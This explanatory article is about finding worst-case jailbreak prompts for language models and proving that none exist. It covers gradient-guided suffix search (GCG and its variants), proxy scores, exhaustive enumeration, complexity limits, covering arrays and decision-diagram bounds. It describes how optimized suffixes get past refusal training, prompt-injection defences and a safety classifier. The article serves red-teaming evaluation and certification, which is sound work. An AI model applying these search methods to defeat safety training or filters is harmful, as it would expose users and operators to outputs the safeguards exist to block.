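# Exact combinatorial optimization for finding worst-case prompts and proving their absence

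## How are worst-case prompts searched for today, and what would an exact search add?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, and computes the probability that each entry comes next. Each run of the model on an input is called a forward pass. To write a reply, the program picks a token, appends it and runs again. A chatbot surrounds the user's message with fixed text: the developer's instructions, markers for where the message starts and stops, and a marker after which the reply begins. The prompt is the user's message together with this fixed text, so the user controls only part of it.

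After initial training, developers train chat models further to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer to a request the model would otherwise refuse. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, mostly by trying odd scenarios. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures, and in automated red teaming a program searches for them.

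Exact combinatorial optimization searches a finite set of choices and returns the best one, with a proof that none is better. For red teaming, that would mean finding the worst prompt in a specified set or proving that the set contains no successful attack. The tools in common use can find a bad prompt, but they can't prove that it is the worst or that no attack exists. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) sort these tools into four approaches: people exploring by hand, language models that propose and refine prompts, models trained with reinforcement learning to write attacks, and discrete search, which changes a text piece by piece to improve a score. Discrete search is the natural comparison for an exact method because it already treats the prompt as a combinatorial object.

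### The formal problem

Write $X$ for the input family, a precisely defined set of inputs, and $f(x)$ for the attack score of an input $x$. The problem is

$$\max_{x \in X} f(x),$$

and an attack succeeds when $f(x) \ge \tau$ for a threshold $\tau$ set in advance. The family could be every prompt that a handful of templates can produce. It could also be every way of filling twenty token positions after a fixed request, which with a vocabulary of 32,000 comes to about $10^{90}$ texts. Ben-Tov and Sharif state the same problem as minimizing a loss, summed over one or more requests. A loss is an attack score with the sign turned round, so "lower loss" and "higher score" mean the same thing. When the sum covers many requests, the answer is a single piece of text meant to work on all of them.

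Ideally $f$ would measure harm. A model normally samples its replies, so one prompt leads to a whole distribution of responses, and Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, write the natural objective as expected harmfulness:

$$f(x) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, \psi(y).$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\psi(y)$ is the harmfulness a judge assigns to $y$. A judge is any rule, classifier or model that decides whether a response counts as harmful.

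A search could cover either of two spaces in the formula, and they are easy to confuse. The maximum runs over the inputs a user might send, while the sum runs over the responses the model might give to one input. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) made the model deterministic, so each prompt had a single response. A proof over inputs in that setting would not cover a deployed model that samples its responses. Conversely, someone could list every likely response to one prompt, find none harmful, and still not know whether a similar prompt could produce a harmful one.

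### Why the score is usually a proxy

Almost nobody who runs a gradient-guided search maximizes expected harmfulness directly, for two reasons. First, the gradient gives little signal at the start. Xu and colleagues show that the gradient of the expectation is an average, over sampled responses, of $\psi(y)$ times the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x)$. Until the search makes progress, practically every sampled response is a refusal, so $\psi(y)$ is close to zero for all of them and the average gives almost no useful direction. Second, the gradient takes a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues note that scoring a long reply properly requires generating it token by token and then differentiating back through all of those passes.

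Their way out was a surrogate: the probability that the reply begins with a chosen string. One forward pass is enough for that. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used an opening that agrees to the request and restates it. If the opening consists of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_H$, the loss is

$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

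The assumption is that a model that starts by agreeing will go on to comply. Zou and colleagues considered using a complete harmful answer as the target but decided against it, because a request has many possible answers and prescribing one would tie the attack to that request.

In *ECHO*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested fairly directly how well the probability of an agreeable opening works as a proxy for a harmful response. They used one search procedure, one model (Llama-2-7B-Chat) and 100 harmful requests, and changed only the score that guided the search. When the score was the probability of an agreeable opening, 8% of requests ended in a harmful response, according to a standard classifier. The figure was 59% when a small model scored the full response for harmfulness, and 1% when the score was random. Their procedure edits whole words, for instance by reordering them or substituting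 synonyms, so the 8% doesn't measure the success rate of the attacks for which Zou and colleagues designed the proxy. It is still some evidence about how well the proxy steers a search toward harmful responses. In the same team's wider comparison, on the newer Llama-3.1-8B, many optimized prompts produced responses that opened agreeably but were evasive after that.

The replacement score is also a proxy, though a closer one, since Wu and colleagues trained it on the verdicts of three larger models. The final judge can be wrong too, but it seems to have been reliable here. Two people who read 200 responses without seeing any scores agreed with the classifier on 94.5% and 91.5% of them. Older success rates are less reliable. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports that early studies often counted any reply that did not open with a stock refusal phrase as a success,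 even if it contained nothing useful.

Other evidence supports the proxy. Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked optimizers by how low they drove the loss and by how harmful the resulting responses were, and found a correlation of 0.90 between the two rankings. This need not conflict with Wu and colleagues' result, because an optimizer that lowers the loss further can be better at jailbreaking on average even if the loss poorly predicts which of two neighbouring prompts gets the more harmful reply. The choice of target string also matters a good deal. When Ben-Tov and Sharif replaced the usual opening with the response of a jailbroken copy of the same model, the median success of the optimized texts on new requests rose by a factor of more than 1.5.

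An exact proof that no prompt in $X$ raises the probability of the chosen opening above the threshold covers only that opening. The model could still give a harmful reply that starts differently, however rigorous the optimization. A prompt can also pass the threshold but produce an agreeable sentence followed by nothing useful.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, is still the reference point for discrete search. It appends a short suffix of tokens to a harmful request and improves the suffix one token at a time.

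If one could afford to try every possible single-token swap, the obvious move would be to make the best one and repeat. With twenty positions and 32,000 tokens that is 640,000 forward passes for a single step. GCG gets around this with a linear estimate. The first layer of a language model turns each token into a vector of numbers, and the loss is a smooth function of those vectors even though the tokens themselves are discrete. Represent the token at position $i$ by a one-hot vector, all zeros except for a one at that token's place in the vocabulary, and differentiate the loss with respect to it. The result $g_i$ has one entry per vocabulary token, and the estimated effect of swapping token $a$ for token $b$ is

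$$\Delta L \approx g_{i,b} - g_{i,a}.$$

A single gradient computation therefore gives an estimate for all 640,000 swaps. For each position, GCG shortlists the tokens with the most promising estimates. It then draws a random batch of swaps from the shortlists, runs the model on each resulting text to get the true loss, keeps the text with the lowest loss, and repeats the process from that text. These model runs account for most of the computation. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts the number at 256,000 per attack in GCG's original configuration.

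None of these parts was new. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, worked in much the same way but chose one position before looking for a swap, whereas GCG compares swaps across all positions. On a test of forcing exact target strings out of the open model Vicuna, that difference raised the success rate from 25% to 88%. Small changes to this kind of search often have large effects, so failing to find a worst-case prompt is weak evidence that none exists.

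### Where the estimate misleads and the search stalls

The linear estimate is the first term of a Taylor expansion, so it is reliable close to the current vector. Token vectors are not close together, and the error from the neglected terms can grow with the distance between the old token and the new one. Li and colleagues compared the predicted ranking of the shortlisted swaps with their true ranking and found an agreement of 0.044, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. Penalizing distant tokens raised it to 0.285. They measured agreement within a shortlist the gradient had already selected, so the result does not show that the gradient is useless for drawing up the shortlist.

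Ben-Tov and Sharif benchmarked 14 optimizers on four open models, using 15 harmful requests, three random starts each, and the same compute limit for every run. They ranked the optimizers within each run by the lowest loss reached, where 1 is best and 14 worst. PAL and MAC, two modest variants of GCG, ranked best, with mean ranks of about 3 and 3.5, while GCG itself averaged about 4.5. A difference in mean rank must reach 1.48 to be statistically significant; PAL's lead over GCG does, but MAC's does not seem to. RAL, a version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers, averaged about 5, roughly level with GCG. So using the gradient improves PAL's mean rank by roughly two places, but a well-designed random search does as well as GCG, which most red-teaming benchmarks still use. Methods that relax the tokens into continuous vectors and then convert them back did worse than any of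 these. The order barely changed on a different task, planting texts in a search index, where the rank correlation with the jailbreak results was 0.94.

A second weakness, unrelated to gradients, is that GCG carries one suffix from step to step and discards the rest of each batch. If every good suffix differs from the current one in two or three places, and each of those changes looks bad on its own, nothing guides the search toward them. GCG also keeps no record of the suffixes it has tried, and Li and colleagues found that about 6% of its evaluations went to suffixes it had already scored.

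The lowest loss at a given step is also not a reliable sign of which candidate to pursue. In *TACS*, Xiao (2026) followed 500-step runs on Llama-3-8B and found that the loss kept falling after about step 350 while the rate of successful attacks hardly moved. Xiao then changed only the rule for which member of each batch survives, adding, among other things, a forecast of how much further each candidate could improve. With the same number of steps, success on that model rose from 20.5% to 96.0%. The same kind of moves could therefore reach far better suffixes that the usual rule missed.

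Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, addressed the same weakness by splitting the search into shorter runs. Instead of one run of 500 updates, they made several short ones, saved the suffix at the end of each, continued only the most promising, and chose the final suffix from all those saved. They optimized on 20 harmful behaviours and tested on 200. GCG's success rate rose from 43.7% to 78.7% on the source model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, and from 52.5% to 69.7% on average across seven other models not used in the search.

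Breadth explains only part of the improvement. The full method also chooses between suffixes partly by how well they do on the hardest behaviours and how many behaviours they cover. When the team chose the final suffix by average loss alone, the usual proxy, success on the source model dropped back to 55.0%, erasing more than half of the improvement. Search time also fell, from 471 minutes to 195, even though both versions make the same total number of updates. The team attributes this to the staged structure of the search, but that does not obviously explain it.

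### What a failed search shows

If a search finds a prompt with $f(x) \ge \tau$, an attack exists, and anyone can check it by running the model, regardless of how the prompt was found. If the search finds nothing, it shows only that the texts it scored fell below $\tau$. GCG's 256,000 evaluations cover a negligible fraction of the roughly $10^{90}$ possible suffixes.

Even a good heuristic, which does not sample blindly, can often miss an input that exists. Carlini and colleagues showed this on problems with a guaranteed solution. They took the small model GPT-2 and a collection of text fragments, and by brute force tried up to a million short contexts in front of each fragment. For some fragments, the model nearly always produced the same next token but produced a different one in rare contexts. Each of these cases became a test in which an attack had to find any context that produced the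 rare token. Of two of the strongest text attacks of the day, ARCA passed 11.1% of the tests and GBDA passed 3.1%. Taking ARCA's failures to mean that no such input exists would therefore have been wrong on about 89% of the tests. Even with ten times as many tokens to work with, ARCA passed only 30.6%.

Optimizers have improved since then, and GCG came out a month later, but the problem remains. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write new attack optimizers, starting from a library of more than 30 published ones. One task was to find a 15-token suffix that makes a model output a given random string of 10 tokens. A solution exists, since 15 tokens leave room for an instruction to repeat the string. After extensive automatic tuning, the best published method reached a loss of 1.41, while the agents' best optimizer reached about a tenth of that. Most of the agents'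 progress came from recombining and retuning known components, so the published methods could have been improved a great deal, but no one could tell this from their results.

The same work shows how a better search can weaken safety claims. Meta-SecAlign-70B is trained to ignore instructions hidden in the documents it reads. The best earlier optimizer, after tuning, got past that training in 82% of test cases, and one written by an agent did so in all of them. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a separate classifier that screens messages for harmful content, success rose from 48% to 80%. Neither model changed between the two measurements, so an attack success rate depends on the search as well as the model. The search's effect on that rate can only be seen when a better search is found.

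### Bounds

Exact methods replace this one-sided evidence with a lower and an upper bound on the worst-case attack score. The lower bound is the highest attack score found so far, and any heuristic can supply one. The upper bound is a value that no input in the family can exceed, so it requires an argument that covers the whole family, including inputs nobody has run. The difference between the bounds is called the gap, and when it reaches zero, the worst case is known.

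Take a template with two slots and three options for each, nine prompts in all, and a threshold of 0.80. The true scores, which the searcher cannot see in advance, are these:

| First slot | Second slot: P | Second slot: Q | Second slot: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

A greedy search starts at A–P, which scores 0.50. It tries the four prompts that are one swap away, gets 0.45, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.30, and stops after evaluating five of the nine prompts. It misses the attack at C–R, which requires changing both slots at once. The search gives a lower bound of 0.50 on the worst-case score but can't show whether any prompt scores higher.

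Suppose a calculation shows that no prompt in the family scores above 0.95. Such a figure usually comes from a relaxation, an easier problem that contains all the real prompts and perhaps some impossible ones, such as a blend of two options in one slot. The worst case then lies between 0.50 and 0.95. This gap of 0.45 contains the 0.80 threshold, so the question stays open. Branch and bound narrows the gap by splitting the family into parts, bounding each part separately and discarding those whose bounds are too low. Splitting by the first slot might give upper bounds of 0.60 for the prompts with A, 0.55 for those with B and 0.95 for those with C. All six prompts with A or B can be discarded because none can reach 0.80. Scoring the remaining three gives a maximum of 0.90, at C–R. This is now both the lower and the upper bound, because every other prompt scores 0.60 or below.

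A safety claim can hold without closing the gap. If C–R scored 0.40 instead and the bound for the prompts with C were 0.70, every part of the family would lie below 0.80. The family would then contain no attack, even though we would know only that the worst case is between 0.50 and 0.70. A loose bound is as good as a tight one for certification if it is below the threshold. A loose bound above the threshold does not rule out an attack, even if it took a lot of computation, as it may for a model with billions of parameters.

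A method is sound if its reports that no attack exists are always true of the formal problem it was given. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether an attack exists. The single calculation that gave 0.95 is sound but incomplete, because it can end without an answer. Greedy search is also incomplete, and it becomes unsound if someone reports its failure to find an attack as "no attack exists". Soundness covers only the formal problem, so a sound result about the probability of a reply's opening doesn't extend to the rest of the reply. The simplest method that is both sound and complete is to score every prompt in the family. This takes one forward pass per prompt if the score is the probability of an opening, and more if a judge has to read the whole reply.

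## When is it possible to try every prompt in a family?

Full enumeration means scoring every prompt in a family, and it requires no knowledge of how the model works. Whether it is feasible depends on how many prompts the family contains and how much compute each evaluation takes.

Suppose a computer evaluates 1,000 prompts a second, though the real rate depends on the model, the hardware and the length of the prompts. A family built from 50 framings (the scenario or style wrapped around a request), 200 requests and 12 languages has 120,000 members, so trying them all takes two minutes. Free suffixes, where any token can stand in any position, take far more work. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each extra position multiplies the work by 128,000.

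| Family | Members | Time at 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 50 framings × 200 requests × 12 languages | 120,000 | 2 minutes |
| Free suffix of one token | 128,000 | 2 minutes |
| Free suffix of two tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 190 days |
| Free suffix of three tokens | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 66,000 years |

More hardware raises this limit only slightly. A thousand such computers could try every two-token suffix in under five hours, but the three-token suffixes would still take them 66 years. Template families are small enough to search even when each prompt needs many forward passes. If a judge has to read a 200-token reply to each prompt, the 120,000 prompts need about 24 million forward passes, which take just under seven hours at 1,000 passes a second, plus the judge's own time.

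In *M$^3$-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) ran this kind of enumeration on four models that answer questions about images. They tested robustness to damaged inputs, not jailbreaks. For each of 1,500 questions, they prepared 20 altered images (blurred, darkened and so on) and 20 altered wordings (typing errors, odd spacing), then tested the original, each alteration alone and all 400 combinations. This produced 2.6 million responses. Of the questions that each of the two Qwen models still answered correctly under every alteration alone, 26% to 29% failed under at least one combination. An average over tests would hide how many questions were affected, because fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on these questions failed.

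Some of Wan and Wang's alterations left the input unchanged, so the 661,500 entries per model contained only 384,069 different inputs. Scoring each distinct input once would have saved 42% of the runs. The results were also not fully repeatable. The models always chose the most probable next token, so each input should have had one fixed response. But when Wan and Wang reran the Qwen failures, only about 90% failed again, and 0.3% to 0.6% of a matched set of passing inputs now failed. The cause may be small rounding differences between runs, which can change the chosen token when two are almost equally probable. A complete list of scores is therefore strictly a proof about one run. To extend the proof to later runs, the evaluator needs either fully reproducible computation or a margin between the highest score and the threshold that is larger than the variation between runs.

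### Why a black-box score requires a full search

A score is a black box if the only way to learn about it is to submit a prompt and read the result. Someone testing a commercial model through its public interface is more or less in this position. With a black-box score, an exact method may have to test every prompt in the family.

Suppose a family has $N$ members, all of which score 0, and a supposedly exact method reports "no attack" after testing fewer than $N$ of them. At least one prompt $x^*$ remains untested. Now imagine a second model with the same scores, except that $x^*$ scores 1. On that model the method would submit the same prompts, get the same zeros and wrongly report "no attack". A method that is never wrong must therefore test all $N$ prompts before it reports that there is no attack.

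Choosing each prompt based on earlier results doesn't help, because every earlier result is 0. Randomness helps only if some risk of error is acceptable, and even then not by much. For any method that tests $q$ of the $N$ prompts, a single attack can be placed where the method finds it with probability at most $q/N$. To be 99% sure of finding one attack wherever it is, a tester therefore has to test 99% of the family. Sampling can support a weaker claim about how common attacks are. Gradients don't remove the problem either, because the score could still jump at an untested prompt.

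An evaluator can therefore skip prompts safely only by using something known about the score or the model. Suppose someone had proved that replacing one word never changes the score by more than 0.1. If a prompt scored 0.5, no prompt within two replacements of it could reach a threshold of 0.8. Or suppose the score were a sum of separate contributions from the framing, the request and the language. An evaluator could score one starting prompt, then change one part at a time to try the other 49 framings, 199 requests and 11 languages. Those 260 evaluations would determine all 120,000 scores. Language models probably don't behave so simply, and the result isn't a proof if the structure is only assumed.

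### What NP-hardness implies

The black-box argument no longer applies when the model's weights are available. The weights determine every score, so an analyst can reason about many prompts without running each one. Computational complexity theory studies how fast such reasoning can be, and its standard reference problem is satisfiability, or SAT. Given a formula of true-or-false variables joined by AND, OR and NOT, the task is to decide whether some setting of the variables makes the formula true.

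SAT belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. For SAT, the proof is the satisfying setting. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Whether such methods exist is the P versus NP question, which was still open when Fortnow and Gasarch reviewed recent AI proofs in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

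Finding the worst-case prompt is NP-hard if the method has to work for every neural network. A few artificial neurons can compute AND, OR or NOT, so for any Boolean formula we can build a network that takes a prompt of $n$ yes-or-no tokens and outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true. A fast exact search that worked on every network would therefore also solve SAT fast.

We can infer little from NP-hardness about one particular model and family, because it describes how the work grows over an endless collection of instances, including ones built to be hard. Trying every prompt in the family of 120,000 takes two minutes whether or not P equals NP. Large instances can also be easy if they have the right structure. Wietheger (2026) notes in *Solving SAT via Treewidth Backdoors in Linear Time* that SAT takes only linear time on formulas of bounded treewidth, where treewidth measures how far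 the connections between variables depart from a tree. Fortnow and Gasarch (2025) point out in *AI and Intro Theory* that current tools can often solve practical instances of SAT, mixed-integer programming and the travelling salesman problem, or come close to the best answer. They treat a hardness proof as a reason to try other approaches rather than give up. A trained language model may still be a hard instance, but NP-hardness doesn't settle whether it is, so somebody has to try.

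### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P and NP differ, no exact method can solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, but this doesn't establish how slow an exact method must be. For sharper estimates, researchers use the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. Under ETH, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least $2^{cn}$, where $n$ is the number of variables. 3-SAT is a form of SAT in which the formula is a list of conditions on three variables each.

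The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a faster algorithm that one of their AI models had found. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives the result in its title: the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. For $n$ variables and $m$ conditions, OpenAI's bound, which Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, set out, is

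$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \, 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

Both results have versions in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs, and by late November there was an elementary one, according to *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026).

A claim that some exact search must take exponential time is now unsupported if its proof assumed ETH. One result that assumed ETH concerns a problem similar to prompt search: given a network of $n$ points, find $k$ that are all linked to one another. Trying every group takes roughly $n^k$ steps, much as trying every suffix of $k$ tokens does, and ETH implied that no algorithm could do substantially better for every $k$. As Fortnow and Gasarch stress, that conclusion may still be true, but it now needs a different argument. NP-hardness results still hold because they never depended on ETH,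 and so does the black-box bound, which depends on no unproved assumption.

No one has shown that SAT is easy, or proved that it is hard. A published paper claimed to prove that SAT requires exhaustive search, but Allender and Williams (2025) replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that its argument makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms. Proving a lower bound is far harder when an algorithm can read the formula than when it can only query a black box with one attack hidden inside, because the proof has to cover every way the algorithm could use the formula.

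The solvers used in practice have not changed. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's parameters that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions. No computer could store an input that large. Practical solvers rely on conflict-driven clause learning. They set variables one at a time and, when they reach a contradiction, add a condition that prevents the same mistake later. Fortnow and Gasarch predict that the new approach will never beat this method.

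The new algorithm also probably wouldn't help with prompt search, for the same reason it doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem: translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Choosing twenty free tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 amounts to about 340 true-or-false choices. The usual translation into 3-SAT would also add variables for the arithmetic in every layer, at least billions of them for a large model. Even with a somewhat smaller exponent, an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially with billions of variables would take far longer than enumerating every combination of the 340 choices.

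### Reusing shared beginnings

Enumeration takes less computation if the prompts in a family begin the same way. In most language models, the values computed at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts share their first 400 tokens, the values for those tokens are identical, so the program can compute them once and reuse them. Reusing them doesn't change the scores, apart from possible rounding differences, so it doesn't weaken the proof.

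Say that the prompts in the template family begin with 300 tokens of fixed instructions, followed by a framing of 100 tokens and then a request of 30 tokens in one of the 12 languages. Processing each prompt from the start takes 120,000 × 430, or 51.6 million tokens. With reuse, the program processes the instructions once, each of the 50 framings once, and only the requests 120,000 times:

$$300 + 50 \times 100 + 120{,}000 \times 30 \approx 3.6 \text{ million tokens}.$$

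That is about a fourteenth of the work. The saving in time is smaller, because processing each new token still involves computing with the stored values of the earlier ones. If the request came before the framing, however, the program would repeat the longer part 120,000 times and process about 12 million tokens. The program can limit memory use by finishing all the prompts under one framing and discarding that framing's values before starting the next.

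Reuse reduces the computation per prompt but not the number of prompts. The model must still process at least the last token of every prompt in the family. Even if reuse cut the computation a hundredfold, trying every three-token suffix would still take 660 years.

### Covering arrays

Testers of ordinary software often face too many combinations to enumerate, and a common answer is the covering array, a small set of tests that includes every combination of a few options at a time. Consider a template with four slots and three options for each, which makes 81 prompts. These nine contain every pair of options from every two slots:

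| Prompt | Framing | Tone | Language | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

For any two slots, each of the nine possible pairs of options appears in exactly one prompt in the array. No smaller set could cover all nine pairs, since each prompt contains one pair for those two slots. If some pair makes an attack succeed whatever fills the other slots, one of these prompts will trigger it. An attack that needs a particular option in each of three slots has a one in three chance of appearing, because the array contains 9 of the 27 possible triples. If it needs a particular option in all four slots, the chance is one in nine. Larger arrays cover every triple or every set of four.

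We can draw conclusions about the other 72 prompts from nine passing tests only if we assume something about how failures arise. According to *TestifAI* (2026), the usual assumption is that most failures involve only a few factors. That is good enough for finding bugs, but to prove that no attack exists, we would have to assume it of all failures. Even for conventional mission-critical software, Kuhn and Kacker warned that testing pairs is not sufficient and that covering larger combinations takes significantly more tests.

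How much time is saved by covering only pairs of options depends on how many slots the family has and how many options each slot has. Five slots with three options each give 243 combinations, and *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that 15 tests cover all pairs. In the family of 50 framings, 200 requests and 12 languages, the framings and requests alone form 10,000 pairs. Covering pairs would at best cut the time from two minutes to ten seconds, which is not worth giving up the proof. For free suffixes, any two positions allow 1.6 × 10¹⁰ pairs of tokens, so covering all pairs would take at least the 190 days needed to test every two-token suffix.

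Garn and colleagues (2023) applied the method to language models in *Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing*, treating each word of a sentence as a slot and its synonyms as the options. Chandrasekaran and colleagues instead tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo changes its answer to a multiple-choice question when the four options appear in a different order. Of the 24 possible orders, six are enough to put any three options in every relative order. The team compared those six with all 23 alternatives to the original order. On four subjects, the six orders found 78%, 88%, 90% and 100% of the questions on which the full set found an inconsistency. On four other subjects, the provider's usage limits stopped the full enumeration, so nobody knows what the six orders missed there.

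These good rates may partly reflect how common inconsistency was. In business ethics, the model was inconsistent on 70 of 100 questions, so six orders picked at random might have done nearly as well as the array. The team did not run that comparison. The model also sometimes gave different answers to the same order. Full enumeration has more chances to pick up these random changes, which may make the array look slightly worse than it was.

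Covering arrays did worse on Wan and Wang's image questions, where failures were much rarer. Wan and Wang treated the type and strength of the image change and the type and strength of the text change as four factors, and built 64 different pairwise arrays of 25 tests each. On average, the arrays found 51% to 57% of the questions that failed on at least one of the 400 combinations, depending on the model. Random sets of 25 found 40% to 46%, while starting with the strongest changes found 61% to 68%. Wan and Wang attribute the arrays' weak results to failures at particular settings of all four factors, which pairwise coverage doesn't target. For the Qwen models, starting with the combinations that had most often broken other models found about 80% of the affected questions, almost as many as an order based on the same model's failures on other images. Even then, 6% to 7% of the questions that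 passed all 25 tests failed on an untested combination.

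## What do decision diagrams compute, and when do they give a useful bound?

Full enumeration scores every prompt separately, and reusing shared beginnings saves only part of that work. Two different openings may also allow the same endings, with the same effects on the score. A decision diagram is a graph that stores these shared endings once, however many openings lead to them. If enough openings share their endings, a small diagram can represent a huge family of prompts, and a computer can find the worst one without scoring each prompt individually.

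### How a diagram finds the worst case

Suppose a classifier used as a safety filter scores a message 12 points above the level at which it would let the message through. Four optional word substitutions would lower the score by 3, 5, 2 and 4 points, regardless of which others are made, and the input family allows at most two of them. The attack score is the total reduction, so an attack succeeds if it reaches 12. The highest possible attack score is 5 + 4 = 9, so no successful attack exists.

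A decision diagram for this problem has one layer of nodes for each decision and a final node where all paths end. Each arc out of a node stands for one option, "substitute" or "leave", and its length is the amount that option adds to the attack score. A path from start to end is one complete set of choices, and its length is the attack score of those choices. The longest path is therefore the worst case.

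Each node has a state, which is the information about earlier choices that determines which options remain and how many points they will add. In this problem, the state is the number of substitutions used so far. After two decisions, making only the first substitution leads to the same state as making only the second, because either way one more substitution is allowed and the same two are available. The diagram therefore uses one node for both. The two paths reach it with 3 and 5 points, and since any way of finishing adds the same amount to each, we only need to keep the higher score, 5.

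The program works through the layers and records the best partial score for each state:

| After considering | None used | One used | Two used |
|---|---|---|---|
| First substitution (3) | 0 | 3 | – |
| Second (5) | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Third (2) | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Fourth (4) | 0 | 5 | 9 |

In general, let $V_j(s)$ be the best partial score that reaches state $s$ after $j$ decisions. If choice $c$ in state $s$ adds $g(s,c)$ and leads to state $\phi(s,c)$, then

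$$V_{j+1}(s') = \max_{s,\,c \,:\, \phi(s,c)=s'} \left[ V_j(s) + g(s,c) \right].$$

This small diagram saves little work, since the family has only 11 members and the diagram has 10 nodes. With 100 possible substitutions and a limit of ten, there are about 1.9 × 10¹³ permitted combinations, but the diagram has only roughly 1,050 nodes, because no layer has more than 11.

A diagram is exact if its paths match the members of the family one to one and each path's length equals its member's true score. The size of an exact diagram generally grows exponentially with the number of decisions, according to the survey *Decision Diagrams for Discrete Optimization* (Castro, Cire and Beck, 2022). Solvers therefore build an approximate diagram with a width limit, which is a maximum number of nodes per layer.

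### Restricted and relaxed diagrams

The program can stay within the width limit by deleting nodes, which gives a restricted diagram. If the limit is one node per layer and the program keeps the node with the best partial score, it keeps "one used" with 3 points, then "two used" with 8 points, and then has no substitutions left. The score of 8 comes from a real combination, so it is a lower bound on the worst case. The program misses the combination that scores 9 because it deleted every path that skips the first substitution.

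The other way is to merge nodes whose states differ, which gives a relaxed diagram. Every real solution survives as a path, but some paths may break the rules, so the longest path is an upper bound. Take a width of two, and whenever a layer has three nodes, merge "none used" with "one used". The merged node keeps the better of the two partial scores and counts as "none used":

| After considering | None used | One used | Two used | After merging |
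|---|---|---|---|---|
| First substitution (3) | 0 | 3 | – | No merge needed |
| Second (5) | 0 | 5 | 8 | 5 and 8 |
| Third (2) | 5 | 7 | 8 | 7 and 8 |
| Fourth (4) | 7 | 11 | 8 | Longest path: 11 |

The path of length 11 uses the second, third and fourth substitutions, one more than the rules allow, because the merges reset the count to zero twice. But 11 is still an upper bound on the score of any permitted combination. An attack needs 12, so the diagram proves that no attack exists, even though it overstates the worst case by two points.

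A relaxed diagram of width one merges all the nodes in each layer, so it no longer enforces the limit on substitutions. Its longest path has length 3 + 5 + 2 + 4 = 14. This is also a valid upper bound, but it is above 12, so it proves nothing.

### What makes a merge sound

Castro and colleagues set out three conditions that the operations researcher John Hooker showed are sufficient for a valid relaxation. First, any choice available in one of the original states must also be available in the merged state. Second, that choice must add at least as much to the score in the merged state as in the original. Third, the state that the choice leads to from the merged state must meet these same conditions relative to the state it leads to from the original.

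The third condition is easy to overlook because the first two can hold without it. If the merged node counted as "one used" instead of "none used", the first two would still hold, since both original states and the merged one allow another substitution. The third would fail because one more substitution takes the merged node to "two used", where the choices end, while it takes the original "none used" state to "one used", which allows another. For reductions of 1, 1, 5 and 5, this diagram gives a maximum of 6, although the last two substitutions together give 10. If the filter were 8 points above its threshold, the program would report that no attack exists when one does.

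Sound merges can still give very different bounds. If the program merges "one used" with "two used" instead, and counts the result as "one used", the longest path in the original example rises from 11 to 14. The order of the decisions matters as well:

| Order of the reductions | Width-1 restricted diagram | Width-2 relaxed diagram |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3, 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 3, 5, 2, 4 | 8 | 11 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 12 |

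The worst case is 9 in every row. Putting the smallest reductions first raises the upper bound to 12, so the proof fails even though the family and the width are unchanged. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so solvers use rules of thumb. In *A Clustering-Based Variable Ordering Framework for Relaxed Decision Diagrams*, Nafar, Römer and Xie (2025) point out that even a rule of thumb can take long enough to slow the whole search. They shortened total solution times on almost all their test problems by applying it to one small group of variables at a time.

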